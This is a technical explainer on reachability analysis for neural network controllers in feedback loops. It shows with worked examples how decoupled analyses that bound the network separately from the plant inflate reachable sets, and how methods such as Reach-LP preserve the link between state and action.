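# Loss of the link between state and action in reachability analysis of neural network controllers

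## Neural network controllers in a feedback loop and their reachable sets

Reachability analysis is used to prove that a control system stays safe. It computes a set that contains every state the system can enter from a given range of starting states. If that set contains no dangerous state, the system cannot reach one. Engineers have used the method for decades, but it is harder to apply when the controller is a neural network. Many tools then analyse the network and the physical system separately, and so lose the link between each state and the action the network produces there. This makes the computed sets larger than the real ones, sometimes so much larger that the analysis cannot prove a safe system safe.

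Researchers have trained neural controllers for vehicles, aircraft collision avoidance, robots and the heating and cooling of buildings. Wang, Zhou and colleagues point out in *POLAR-Express* that no number of simulations can establish that every run avoids an obstacle. Each simulation starts from one state, and a range of starting states contains infinitely many. Systems with such controllers have several names, including "neural feedback loops" and "neural network control systems", both listed in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026).

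### The closed loop

The plant is the physical system under control, such as a car or a pendulum. Its state x is a list of numbers (positions, speeds, angles) that describes it completely at one moment. The controller is a neural network π that takes the state as input and outputs an action u, for example an acceleration or a torque. In discrete time the plant follows a rule x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)). Setting u(t) = π(x(t)) closes the loop:

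x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))).

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the whole right-hand side as a single map g(x(t)), which shows that the state determines both the action and the next state. Real systems also have some noise. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, allow bounded errors in both the sensor readings and the plant's motion, but each measurement still leads to exactly one action.

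In the running example, the state is a single number, x. The plant is x' = x + u, where x' is the next state, and the controller sets u = −0.5x. Each step halves the state, so a run starting at 1 goes to 0.5, then 0.25, and converges to zero.

Most physical plants follow a differential equation, dx/dt = f(x, u), while the controller runs on a computer that acts only at intervals. In the model that Wang and colleagues use, the controller reads the state at times 0, δ, 2δ and so on, where δ is the control step, and holds the action constant in between. During the step that begins at time kδ, the state follows dx/dt = f(x, u_k) with u_k = π(x(kδ)), so the action does not respond to changes in the state until the next step begins.

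Holding the action constant between samples changes how the system behaves. Take the plant dx/dt = u with a control step of one second and the same controller, −0.5x. The state moves linearly from x to 0.5x over each step, which matches the discrete example at every sampling time. If the controller updated its action continuously, the state would be about 0.61x after one second. This difference can change whether a controller meets its specification. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. Three tools that hold the action between samples proved that a pendulum controller meets its specification. A fourth, immrax, assumes continuous feedback, and under that assumption the same controller fails.

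In one of the competition's problems, one car follows another, and a network sets the rear car's acceleration command every 0.1 seconds from five inputs, including that car's speed and the gap to the car ahead. The front car brakes suddenly. The task is to prove that the gap stays above a safe distance for the next five seconds, which requires following the loop through 50 control steps.

### What a ReLU controller computes

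A feed-forward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and applies a fixed function to every entry of the result. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), relu(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer usually omits this function so that the output can be negative.

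Two ReLU neurons are enough to build the controller of the running example:

h₁ = relu(x), h₂ = relu(−x), u = −0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂.

For x = 2 the first neuron gives 2, the second gives 0, and the action is −1. For x = −3 the neurons give 0 and 3, and the action is 1.5. In both cases u = −0.5x, as intended.

A ReLU neuron either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. As long as no neuron switches, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant, and its slope changes only where some neuron's input crosses zero. The two linear pieces in the running example happen to form one straight line, but the pieces of a trained network do not, and there may be a great many of them. The car-following controller has five layers of 20 neurons, so it has up to 2^100 on-off patterns, although only a fraction of these can occur over any particular set of states. Like other controllers in this field,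 it is small by the standards of image recognition. No controller in the 2026 competition has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. Some controllers use smooth functions such as tanh instead of ReLU, and those networks have no linear pieces.

### Reachable sets and what an enclosure can prove

Let X₀ be the set of possible starting states. The reachable set R_t contains every state the loop can be in at time t. Everett and colleagues define it recursively, with R₀ = X₀ and R_{t+1} equal to the set of all f(x, π(x)) with x in R_t. In the running example, R₀ = [−1, 1], R₁ = [−0.5, 0.5], R₂ = [−0.25, 0.25], and so on.

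Exact answers are rarely available outside such toy cases. For ReLU networks, mixed-integer programming can find the exact extremes of the output over a set of inputs. But the problem is NP-complete, and Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, reports that solving times are often prohibitive for networks of reasonable size. Those times are for a single pass through the network, which is only part of one step of the feedback loop. Nonlinear plants raise a more basic obstacle, because exact reachability for general nonlinear systems is undecidable (no algorithm can answer every instance correctly) and their differential equations seldom have closed-form solutions.

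Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains R_t and possibly other states. If a computed set contains R_t and the tool encloses every successor of every state in it, the result contains R_{t+1}. By induction, the computed sets include every state the system can reach, though they can grow too large.

Reachable sets are usually used for reach-avoid verification, which checks that the system reaches a goal set and avoids certain unsafe sets on the way. In the version that Everett and colleagues give, the last computed set must lie inside the goal, and no computed set may touch the unsafe states for its time step. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines the reach condition more loosely, allowing each trajectory to enter the goal at a different step. However, its set-based test still requires the entire computed set to lie in the goal at a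 single step. A system whose trajectories pass through a narrow goal one after another would satisfy the definition but fail the test, even with exact sets.

These tests can prove only that a system is safe. If the computed set contains no unsafe states, neither does the reachable set inside it, so the system is safe. If the computed set does contain unsafe states, the system may still never enter them. Suppose that in the running example every state above 0.8 is unsafe after the first step. The true reachable set is [−0.5, 0.5], so the system is safe. A tool that computes [−0.7, 0.7] proves this, but one that computes [−1.2, 1.2] doesn't, even though both sets correctly enclose the reachable set. To show that a system is unsafe, a tool needs an actual trajectory that breaks the rule. This is why the competition report has three verdicts: verified, falsified and unknown.

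A tool can prove that a safe system is safe only if it encloses the reachable set tightly enough. In the competition's quadrotor problem, a small aircraft with 12 state variables must climb to a narrow band of altitudes within five seconds and remain there, starting from positions and velocities anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all analyzed the same controller and plant. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that the controller meets these requirements. CROWN-Reach took almost an hour and had to cut the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach returned "unknown". Sasaki and colleagues write that simulations suggested the controller was correct, but JuliaReach's sets were precise enough to prove it only from starting ranges a hundred times narrower.

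### Boxes and interval arithmetic

A computer needs a finite description of an infinite set of states. The simplest is a box, which gives one interval for each coordinate: this speed lies between 30 and 30.2, that position between 10 and 11. Interval arithmetic then replaces each operation on numbers by an operation on intervals whose result is certain to contain every possible value. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, sets out the rules. For addition, one adds the lower ends and the upper ends:

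[1, 5] + [100, 200] = [101, 205].

Multiplying two intervals requires all four products of their ends, because a negative factor turns a lower end into an upper one. The smallest and largest products are the ends of the result. For [−1, 1] × [−3, −2] the products are 3, 2, −3 and −2, so the result is [−3, 3]. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends is enough, which gives relu([−2, 3]) = [0, 3]. With these rules a tool can propagate a box through a whole network, neuron by neuron.

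Interval bounds are sometimes enough for a proof. In the car-following problem, the front car starts at a position in [90, 110] and the rear car in [10, 11], so the gap lies in [90 − 11, 110 − 10] = [79, 100]. The safe distance is 10 + 1.4v, where v is the rear car's speed. For v in [30, 30.2], it lies in [52, 52.28]. Since 79 exceeds 52.28, every possible starting state is safe. It is harder to keep such a margin through 50 steps of braking.

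A box's weakness is that it treats its coordinates as independent. Albarghouthi's example is the diagonal line of points (x, x) with x between 0 and 1. The smallest box around it is the unit square, which also contains (0, 1) and (1, 0). The box keeps the correct range for each coordinate but not the constraint that the two are equal.

### The loop that most tools share

Tools differ a good deal in how they describe sets, but most follow the same scheme, which Wang and colleagues set out as a short algorithm. It starts with the set of initial states, X₀. At each control step i, the tool

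1. encloses the controller's outputs over the current set X_i, giving a set of actions U_i;
2. encloses the plant's motion from X_i under the actions in U_i;
3. takes the states at the end of the control step as the next set, X_{i+1}, and starts again.

In continuous time, the second stage must also cover the moments between samples, since a car can hit an obstacle between two sensor readings. The tool does this with flowpipes, which are sets that enclose all states the plant passes through during a time interval.

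The scheme is popular because specialists in machine learning had already built tools for the first stage, and specialists in control had built tools for the second. Joining them also takes little new theory, and the combination is correct if each half is correct. But any overestimate in one round becomes part of the input to the next. Everett identifies this compounding as a basic difficulty of feedback loops that does not arise when a network classifies a single image. If each step widened the computed set by 5 per cent relative to the true one, the computed set would be more than 11 times as wide as the true one after 50 steps.

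Some of the slack enters in the third stage, when the tool stores the new set. Li and colleagues show how to bound the closed-loop map g, controller and plant together, and repeat this at each time step, storing the result as a box. Akinwande and colleagues use a similar procedure by default, and they note that the boxes discard the relations between coordinates at every step, and with them the relations between one time and another.

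Another loss can occur earlier, when the first stage passes its result to the second. In the running example with X₀ = [−1, 1], interval arithmetic puts both neurons in [0, 1] and the action in [−0.5, 0.5], which is exactly the range of −0.5x. But if the second stage receives only the state and action intervals, it cannot exclude the state 1 together with the action 0.5, a pair that the controller never produces. A tool can avoid this by passing on more than a range, for instance a Taylor model (a polynomial in the state plus an error interval) or zonotopes (sets built from named unknowns that state and action can share).

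Some early tools passed on only the range of the network's outputs. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), these tools often had large over-approximation errors. Wang and colleagues report the same problem with methods that simply combine interval bounds on the network with a reachability tool for the plant. They attribute the errors mainly to ignoring how the controller and the plant interact.

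## How bounding the controller separately enlarges the reachable set

An analysis is decoupled if it passes on only the range of the network's outputs, and so pairs every state in the current set with every action in that range. Pairs that the controller would never produce enlarge the next set, even while the real system settles down. This error comes from a weakness of interval arithmetic.

### The dependency problem

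The expression x − x is always 0, but if x can be any number in [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1]. The subtraction rule uses only the two intervals, without the information that both stand for the same number, so its result also covers the case where the first x is 0 and the second is 1. Interval arithmetic treats every occurrence of a variable in a formula as an independent variable, which is called the dependency problem.

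The computed range therefore depends on how one writes the formula. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) illustrates this with a function whose first output is (x₁ + x₂)², where both variables lie in [−1, 1]. Each variable appears once in this form, so interval arithmetic gives the true range, [0, 4]. The expanded form x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂² gives [0, 1] + [−2, 2] + [0, 1] = [−2, 4], although a square cannot be negative. If one cuts the starting square into 1,024 equal pieces and bounds the expanded form on each, the lower end rises from −2 to about −0.24, because two appearances of the same variable cannot differ by much within a small piece.

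A feedback loop has the same structure. In x' = x + π(x), the state appears twice, once directly and once inside the controller. When π(x) = −0.5x, a person can simplify x − 0.5x to 0.5x, and interval arithmetic then gives the exact range. Nobody can simplify a trained network of 100 neurons that way. In a decoupled analysis, one tool handles the network and another handles the plant, so the two occurrences of x never appear in the same formula.

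### A graph replaced by a product

For a set of states X, the pairs that the loop can actually produce form the graph of the controller over X:

G = {(x, π(x)) : x in X}.

A decoupled analysis computes a set U that contains every action π(x) for x in X. It then gives the plant the product set

X × U = {(x, u) : x in X, u in U}.

The next set should be the image of G under the plant. The tool computes the image of X × U, which contains it.

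In the running example with X = [−1, 1], the controller's graph is the line segment from (−1, 0.5) to (1, −0.5), and the product is the rectangle with that segment as its diagonal. The next state, x + u, lies between −0.5 and 0.5 on the segment, but it is 1.5 and −1.5 at the rectangle's other two corners, (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5). Everett and colleagues call this procedure excessively conservative because, "barring pathological examples", a controller does not apply both of its extreme actions at every state.

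The product set is the same set one would use for a plant x' = f(x, w) with no controller, where w is a disturbance that can take any value in U at any time. The analysis has therefore replaced the feedback with a disturbance of the same size. Jafarpour and colleagues describe this as treating the controller as an adversary. The analysis must cover the worst case, in which an opponent sees the state and picks the most harmful action in U.

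A decoupled proof has to show that the system is safe under every controller whose actions stay within the computed ranges, including one that reads the wrong sensor or responds in the wrong direction. Many feedback loops are unsafe under some of these controllers, and more computing power cannot prove them safe with their actual controllers unless the analysis restores some of the relation between state and action.

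### The running example over five steps

The radius of an interval is half its width. In the running example, the decoupled analysis starts from [−1, 1], which has radius 1. The action again lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so the next state lies in

[−1, 1] + [−0.5, 0.5] = [−1.5, 1.5].

A state interval of radius r always leads to an action interval of radius 0.5r and a new state interval of radius 1.5r. Over five steps, the computed radii are 1.5, 2.25, 3.38, 5.06 and 7.59, while the true radii are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.063 and 0.031. The final computed set is 243 times as wide as the true one. The computed sets grow as if the system were unstable, although it converges to zero.

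This calculation uses the exact output range, so a more powerful network verifier would return the same interval. If the verifier overestimated the range by 10 per cent, the radius would grow by a factor of 1.55 per step. Removing the overestimate would reduce the factor to 1.5, which is still three times the correct value of 0.5. A sharper output range can remove only the error in U, but most of the excess comes from pairing U with every state.

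The controller u = +0.5x, which pushes the state away from zero, also has the output range [−0.5r, 0.5r] over [−r, r]. The decoupled analysis therefore computes the same sets for it, and for this controller they are exact. The output range alone is not enough to tell whether a controller stabilizes or destabilizes this plant.

Cutting the state set into pieces helps because the controller's range over a narrow piece is narrow. If the tool cuts an interval of radius r into N equal pieces, runs a decoupled step on each and takes the union, the new radius is (0.5 + 1/N)r. With two pieces the radius stays the same, with three it shrinks, and with ten it falls to 0.6r. But the tool must make new cuts at every step, and the number of pieces rises exponentially with the number of state variables. If each of the quadrotor's 12 variables needed three pieces, the tool would have to process 3^12 = 531,441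 boxes.

Cutting only the starting set into pieces delays the growth. Each piece still grows 50% wider at every step, while its centre moves toward zero. With 100 pieces in the running example, the union has radius 0.11 after five steps, far below the 7.59 without cutting, but by 20 steps its radius has reached 33.

A faster controller doesn't remove the problem either. In the continuous version of the example, dx/dt = u with u = −0.5x, a control step of δ seconds multiplies the true radius by 1 − 0.5δ and the decoupled radius by 1 + 0.5δ. With δ = 0.1, these factors are 0.95 and 1.05 per step, or 0.60 and 1.63 over ten steps (one second). Shorter steps make each error smaller, but there are more of them, and the decoupled radius still grows by about 65 per cent a second as δ approaches zero.

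### Growth rates for linear systems

For linear systems, we can calculate the loss exactly. Let the plant be x' = Ax + Bu and the controller u = Kx, where A, B and K are matrices. Let the current set be a box centred at zero, with the radius in each coordinate given by the vector r. For any matrix M, let |M| be the matrix of the absolute values of its entries. The tightest box around the values of Mx, for x in the current set, has radii |M|r, because each coordinate of x can independently take the sign that makes its contribution largest.

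A coupled analysis first combines plant and controller into x' = (A + BK)x. Its new radii are

r' = |A + BK| r.

A decoupled analysis first computes the exact range of each action, with radii |K|r. It then adds the effect of the state and the effect of the action as if they were unrelated:

r' = (|A| + |B||K|) r.

Each entry of the second matrix is at least as large as the corresponding entry of the first, because |a + b| is at most |a| + |b|. For the running example, with A = 1, B = 1 and K = −0.5, the formulas give the factors 0.5 and 1.5.

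Consider an object that moves along a line, with its position p and speed v as the state and its acceleration as the action. This plant is known as the double integrator. With a control step of one second, its matrices are A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and B = [0.5, 1], so that p' = p + v + 0.5u and v' = v + u. Let K = [−0.4, −1], which means u = −0.4p − v. Substituting this into the plant gives the closed loop

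p' = 0.8p + 0.5v, v' = −0.4p.

The matrices that govern the two analyses are

|A + BK| = [[0.8, 0.5], [0.4, 0]] and |A| + |B||K| = [[1.2, 1.5], [0.4, 2]].

Starting from a box with radius 1 in both coordinates, the radius of the position develops as follows.

| Step | Tightest bound on the true set | Coupled analysis, stored as a box each step | Decoupled analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
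| 1 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 2.70 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 1.24 | 6.84 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 1.25 | 17.0 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 1.25 | 42.2 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 1.25 | 104 |

The largest absolute eigenvalue of each matrix is the long-run growth factor per step. It is about 0.45 for the true set (governed by A + BK), exactly 1.0 for the coupled boxes, and about 2.47 for the decoupled boxes.

The coupled boxes stop shrinking because of the wrapping effect. The closed loop rotates the set while shrinking it, so an axis-aligned box around the result includes corners that contain no reachable states. The next step propagates those corners as if they were reachable and encloses the result in another box.

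Wrapping explains none of the decoupled growth in this example. At the corner state (1, 1), the computed range of actions is [−1.4, 1.4]. If the plant receives 1.4, the next state is (2.7, 2.4), a corner of the next decoupled box. The largest action in the new range, 3.48, then leads to (6.84, 5.88), which is also a corner. A decoupled analysis must include this run however finely it describes the set of states, because it pairs every state with every action in the range. Replacing the boxes with a better shape would bring the third column of the table closer to the true values but leave the fourth unchanged. The running example also shows decoupled growth without wrapping, since it is one-dimensional and an interval has no empty corners.

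### When the loss is small

The loss depends on how much the action varies over the current set. If all actions in U lie within a distance d of one another, each computed next state differs by at most |B|d from the one the real controller would produce from the same starting point. If the controller is constant over the set, d is zero and the decoupled step is as good as a coupled one. This can happen when a controller reaches its limits, for example when it commands full braking everywhere in the current box.

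The box bounds also lose nothing if there is only one action and it pushes in the same direction as the plant's own motion. In the linear formulas, |a + b| equals |a| + |b| when a and b have the same sign or one of them is zero. Reversing the sign of K in the double integrator makes every entry of BK positive, like the nonzero entries of A, so the matrices in the two formulas become identical. With several actions this condition is not enough, because a decoupled analysis also separates the actions from one another. Two thrusters that always push equally hard in opposite directions have no net effect, but the analysis must allow for both pushing the same way.

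Engineers seldom want a controller that reinforces the plant's motion. The double integrator with the reversed K is unstable, and its true sets grow by a factor of 2.47 per step. Stabilizing controllers usually have to counteract the plant's own motion. Then a and b have opposite signs, and the decoupled analysis adds two effects that should cancel.

Some systems can tolerate the error. If the plant is x' = 0.3x + u with u = −0.2x, the true factor is 0.1 and the decoupled factor is 0.5. The computed sets are too wide but still shrink to zero, because the plant is stable enough to tolerate a disturbance of that size. Even a growing set can be acceptable if the time horizon is short or the safety margin is wide.

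### Tools that separate the network from the plant

Jafarpour and colleagues call the decoupled method the "input-output approach" and give two examples from 2020: simulation-guided interval analysis and the tool NNV. The two lose the link between state and action at different points.

Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, introduced simulation-guided interval analysis to tighten the bounds on a network's output. Interval arithmetic tends to overestimate less on small input boxes, so the method cuts the input box into pieces. It first runs the network on many sample inputs and draws a box around the outputs. If the interval bounds for a piece already lie inside that box, further cuts cannot improve the overall range, so the method does not cut that piece again. Otherwise it halves the piece and checks each half, down to a fixed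 minimum size. For a network that predicts the position of a robot arm, this took 397 pieces and 0.14 seconds, while an earlier method with uniform cuts needed 16,384 pieces and 4.4 seconds for the same range.

While it runs, the algorithm stores each piece of the input with its own output interval. These small rectangles cover the controller's graph, so they preserve much of the relation between state and action. But the algorithm returns only the union of the output intervals. For the closed loop, Xiang and colleagues pass this union and the full set of states to a tool for differential equations as two separate arguments. They do so because such tools already exist and because they see the network as the main difficulty. The refinement therefore improves only the output range used in the plant analysis. In the running example, all of the loss occurs even though the output range is exact.

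The method can still be precise enough to prove safety. Xiang and colleagues applied it to a version of the car-following problem whose controller has two layers of 20 tanh neurons and acts every 0.2 seconds. They used CORA for the plant and proved that the gap stays safe for all 25 control steps. The initial gap was at least 83 metres and the initial required distance at most 52.3, which left a generous margin of more than 30 metres for real braking and computational error combined.

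*NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) handles the link between state and action differently depending on the plant. It describes the network's possible outputs with star sets. Each point in a star set is a fixed centre plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors, where the weights must satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Unlike in a zonotope, these inequalities can tie the weights to one another. If the plant is linear, NNV uses the same weights to describe the state and the action, so choosing their values fixes both at once and keeps each state paired with its action. Tran and colleagues report that this eliminates an explosion in set size that occurred with their earlier method based on polyhedra.

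So NNV is not a decoupled tool for linear plants, despite Jafarpour and colleagues' general description. Its exact analysis can become slow, because each ReLU neuron that can be both on and off may split a star set in two, and the number of sets grows quickly over time. NNV's faster option encloses all the sets in one box after each step. This keeps the relation between state and action within a step but discards the relations between state coordinates from one step to the next, as in the coupled column of the table above.

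For nonlinear plants, NNV passes the network's output to CORA, which works with zonotopes, and the conversion loses the original unknowns. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) identifies this conversion as the weak point of such tool chains. Each control cycle requires converting sets from the plant's format to the network's and back. If the tools are used as black boxes, each conversion can lose relations among the state variables and between state and action.

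Tran and colleagues' car-following experiment does not measure this loss. With a linear plant, NNV proved safety for three of six ranges of the front car's starting speed. With a slightly nonlinear plant, which adds a small friction term, it found all six unsafe. In this mode, NNV reports a range as unsafe only after finding a simulated run that breaks the safety rule, so loose sets cannot explain the result. Tran and colleagues blame the mismatch between the linear model used in training and the nonlinear plant.

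### A controller with only five actions

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) builds a similar chain for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In this version, the controller chooses once a second among five commands: keep straight, or turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. It has five networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and the previous command determines which network runs. DynIBEX, a tool that solves differential equations with guaranteed error bounds, encloses the aircraft's motion in boxes. ReluVal, a network verifier based on intervals, bounds the five scores that determine the next command.

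Since there are only five commands, the analysis can store each box of states together with the command that applies to it. Clavière and colleagues say that this captures the dependency between state and command, and it does capture how the command varies from one box to another. If ReluVal shows that only one command is possible for a box, the controller is constant there and the pairing is exact.

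When a box allows several commands, the analysis does not record which states in it lead to which command. Suppose the controller turns left on one side of a boundary and right on the other, and the box straddles the boundary. The analysis makes one copy of the whole next box for "left" and another for "right", so states whose real command is "left" also appear with "right". To keep the number of boxes manageable, the procedure also merges boxes that share a command. In the ACAS Xu experiment, it allowed only five boxes at a time for each starting cell, so each command could end up with a single box that also covered any empty space between the boxes merged into it.

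Small starting cells make it less likely that a box straddles such a boundary. Clavière and colleagues divided the possible encounters into 198,764 cells, defined by the other aircraft's position on a circle of 8,000 feet and its heading. When the proof failed for a cell, they split it into eight smaller ones, and split those again if necessary. The analysis took about 12 days, proved 90.3 per cent of the starting set safe and left the rest undecided. For encounters from the front left or front right, it proved only about 75 per cent safe.

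This work also shows the main advantage of the decoupled design. The controller converts coordinates, switches between networks and picks the command with the lowest score. Clavière and colleagues note that earlier closed-loop methods did not apply because they assumed a single network whose output goes straight to the plant. A chain of separate tools only needs a correct bound for each part, and the usual induction over time steps then proves the whole procedure correct. The proof does not depend on how either tool works internally, so a user can replace either with a better one.

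Jafarpour and colleagues write that the approach is also popular because it is usually fast and applies to many types of networks and plants. Methods that preserve the relation between state and action have to work with functions instead of plain sets. Jafarpour and colleagues find that these methods often need much more computation and generally scale poorly to large systems.

### A chain that fails after two steps

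Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, tested a decoupled chain directly against a coupled method. Their example is Tora, a benchmark in which a motor turns a rotating mass. It has four state variables and one action:

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 0.1 sin(x₃), dx₃/dt = x₄, dx₄/dt = u.

The controller has three hidden layers with 300 neurons in total and is meant to bring all four variables to zero. It acts once a second. The starting set is only 0.01 wide in every coordinate, and the goal is to enclose all runs for 20 seconds.

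In the decoupled version, Sherlock computed the range of the network's output, and Flow* computed the plant's motion by enclosing the solutions of its differential equations with Taylor models. After two control steps, the error was too large for Flow* to continue. In the coupled version, the plant received a polynomial in the state plus an error interval instead of the range. That analysis continued past 20 control steps and stayed close to the simulated runs.

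A rough calculation shows how the error begins. Dutta and colleagues fitted a polynomial to the network over a region that contains the starting set, and in it the action falls by about 2.1 for each unit by which x₄ rises. Over one second, the plant adds the action to x₄. The old x₄ is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2.1 = −1.1, which scales the width of its interval by 1.1. A decoupled analysis adds the two effects as if they were independent and scales the width by 1 + 2.1 = 3.1. Including the other three variables, which contribute the same amount in both cases, the width of the x₄ interval grows from 0.01 to about 0.033 if the analysis keeps the relation between state and action, and to about 0.053 if it doesn't. The next control step starts from the larger set, and the network's range over that set is wider too.

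In the experiments by Dutta and colleagues, the direct combination of Flow* and Sherlock failed on every benchmark, including Tora. The benchmarks had plants with 2 to 17 state variables and networks with about 50 to 500 neurons. Dutta and colleagues chose these problems to demonstrate their own method, so the result does not mean that decoupled chains always fail. The car-following proof by Xiang and colleagues is a counterexample.

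Dutta and colleagues attribute the failures to the wrapping effect, and Schilling and colleagues use the same term for the error that builds up through repeated conversions. This usage is broader than the one above and can suggest the wrong remedy. Wrapping in the narrow sense comes from the shape of the stored sets, so a more flexible shape reduces it. In the Tora experiment, Flow* already described the plant's motion with Taylor models, which are far more flexible than boxes, but the decoupled chain still failed. The analysis worked when Flow* received the action as a function of the state.

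## Affine bounds on the action as a function of the state: Reach-LP

A tool can bound the action by two functions of the state instead of two numbers, with one function never exceeding the action and the other never falling below it. If both functions are affine (linear plus a constant), the tool can substitute them into the equations of a linear plant and collect terms, much as one simplifies x − 0.5x to 0.5x. Reach-LP, a method by Everett and colleagues, uses this idea. It gets its affine functions from CROWN, an algorithm that Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, originally designed to prove that small changes to an input, such as an image, cannot change a classifier's answer.

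### Two lines around each ReLU

CROWN needs to know an interval [a, b] that contains a neuron's input z. If a is at least zero or b is at most zero, the neuron cannot switch and needs no approximation. If a is negative and b is positive, the neuron can switch, and CROWN encloses its bent graph between two lines:

s·z ≤ relu(z) ≤ b(z − a)/(b − a).

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (a, 0) and (b, b). The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope s between 0 and 1 is valid. It coincides with the flat part of the ReLU when s = 0 and with the rising part when s = 1. For an input in [−1, 3], the upper line is 0.75(z + 1). It is farthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0 but the line allows 0.75.

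Zhang and colleagues set s to 1 if b is at least as large as |a|, and to 0 otherwise. This minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, always gave both lines the same slope, b/(b − a). Choosing the slope separately for each neuron let Zhang and colleagues prove that input changes up to 26 per cent larger were harmless. For smooth functions such as tanh, CROWN uses tangents and chords. *Certified but Private* (2026), which develops zero-knowledge proofs of guarantees about neural networks, still relies on CROWN's two lines per neuron.

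### From single neurons to the whole controller

CROWN works backwards from the output. The action is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer, plus a constant. To get an upper bound on the action, CROWN replaces each neuron that has a positive weight by its upper line and each neuron that has a negative weight by its lower line, since a negative weight turns a lower bound into an upper one. The result is an affine function of the inputs to that layer. Those inputs are weighted sums of the neurons one layer earlier, so CROWN repeats the replacement until only the state is left. The lower bound on the action uses the opposite lines. With several actions written as a vector, the outcome is

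Φx + β ≤ π(x) ≤ Ψx + α for every x in the current set X.

The matrices Φ and Ψ have one row for each action and one column for each state variable. The bounds hold only on X, because the interval [a, b] of each neuron depends on which states can occur. CROWN finds these intervals by first running the same backward procedure for every earlier layer. For a network with m layers of n neurons, the running time grows as m²n³. Zhang and colleagues bounded networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, and most neural controllers are far smaller.

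Affine functions also reduce the dependency problem inside the network. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz, 2022) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, in [−1, 1]. One neuron is at most 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, another is at most 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 1, and the next layer adds the two and subtracts 0.5. Adding the functions cancels x₂, so the result is at most x₁ + 1.5, which is at most 2.5. Replacing each function by its largest value, 2, before adding would give a looser bound of 3.5.

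They also explain why it matters whether a tool carries affine bounds forwards or backwards through the network. A tool that works forwards may use a neuron's upper line along one path and its lower line along another, although the neuron has only one output at a time. Working backwards avoids this, because the tool adds up all the paths from a neuron to the output before it picks a line. However, the number of passes then grows with the square of the number of layers.

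Maximizing Ψx + α and minimizing Φx + β over X turns the affine functions into an output range. Verifiers for isolated networks return this range as their result, and a decoupled analysis passes it to the plant. Reach-LP substitutes the functions into the plant's equation before maximizing or minimizing.

### Substituting the bounds into the plant

Let the plant be x' = Ax + Bu + c, where c is a known constant vector. Reach-LP encloses the next set with flat faces, one for each direction, given by a row vector d. For a box, the directions are the positive and negative coordinate axes. To place a face, Reach-LP needs an upper bound on dx', which measures how far the next state lies in that direction. The tightest bound is the maximum of d(Ax + Bπ(x) + c) over X, which is hard to find because π is a neural network. Reach-LP computes an upper bound on this maximum in four steps.

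1. It computes the row vector dB, whose entry for each action shows how strongly that action pushes the next state in direction d.
2. For each action with a positive or zero entry, it takes the upper affine bound, Ψx + α. For each action with a negative entry, it takes the lower one, Φx + β.
3. It collects the chosen rows in a matrix Υ and the chosen constants in a vector γ, and substitutes them into the plant. This gives dx' ≤ d(A + BΥ)x + d(Bγ + c).
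4. It maximizes the right-hand side over X.

In the double integrator from the previous section, B is [0.5, 1], so a positive action increases both position and speed. The upper ends of both intervals therefore use the upper bound on the action. A slanted face that limits p − v has the direction d = [1, −1], which gives dB = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. This face uses the lower bound because a smaller action makes p − v larger.

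The third step preserves the relation between state and action. It combines the direct effect of the state, dAx, and its effect through the controller, dBΥx, into a single term, so opposing effects cancel before Reach-LP computes the maximum. A decoupled analysis maximizes the two effects separately. Because the maximum of a sum is never larger than the sum of the maxima, Reach-LP's faces are never looser than those of a decoupled analysis that uses the same affine bounds on the same set.

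If X is a polytope (a set defined by linear inequalities), the fourth step is a linear program, which gives the method its name. If X is a box with centre x₀ and radii r, there is a formula. Writing m for the row vector d(A + BΥ), the largest value of mx is

mx₀ + |m|r,

as in the linear formulas of the previous section. The same idea works for balls in other norms: if a p-norm defines the ball, the second term uses the dual q-norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. A Euclidean ball, for instance, has p = q = 2. The formula returned the same sets as a linear-programming solver in tests by Everett and colleagues, but took 0.017 seconds instead of 0.229 for the double integrator, and 0.11 instead of 2.4 for a quadrotor model with six state variables.

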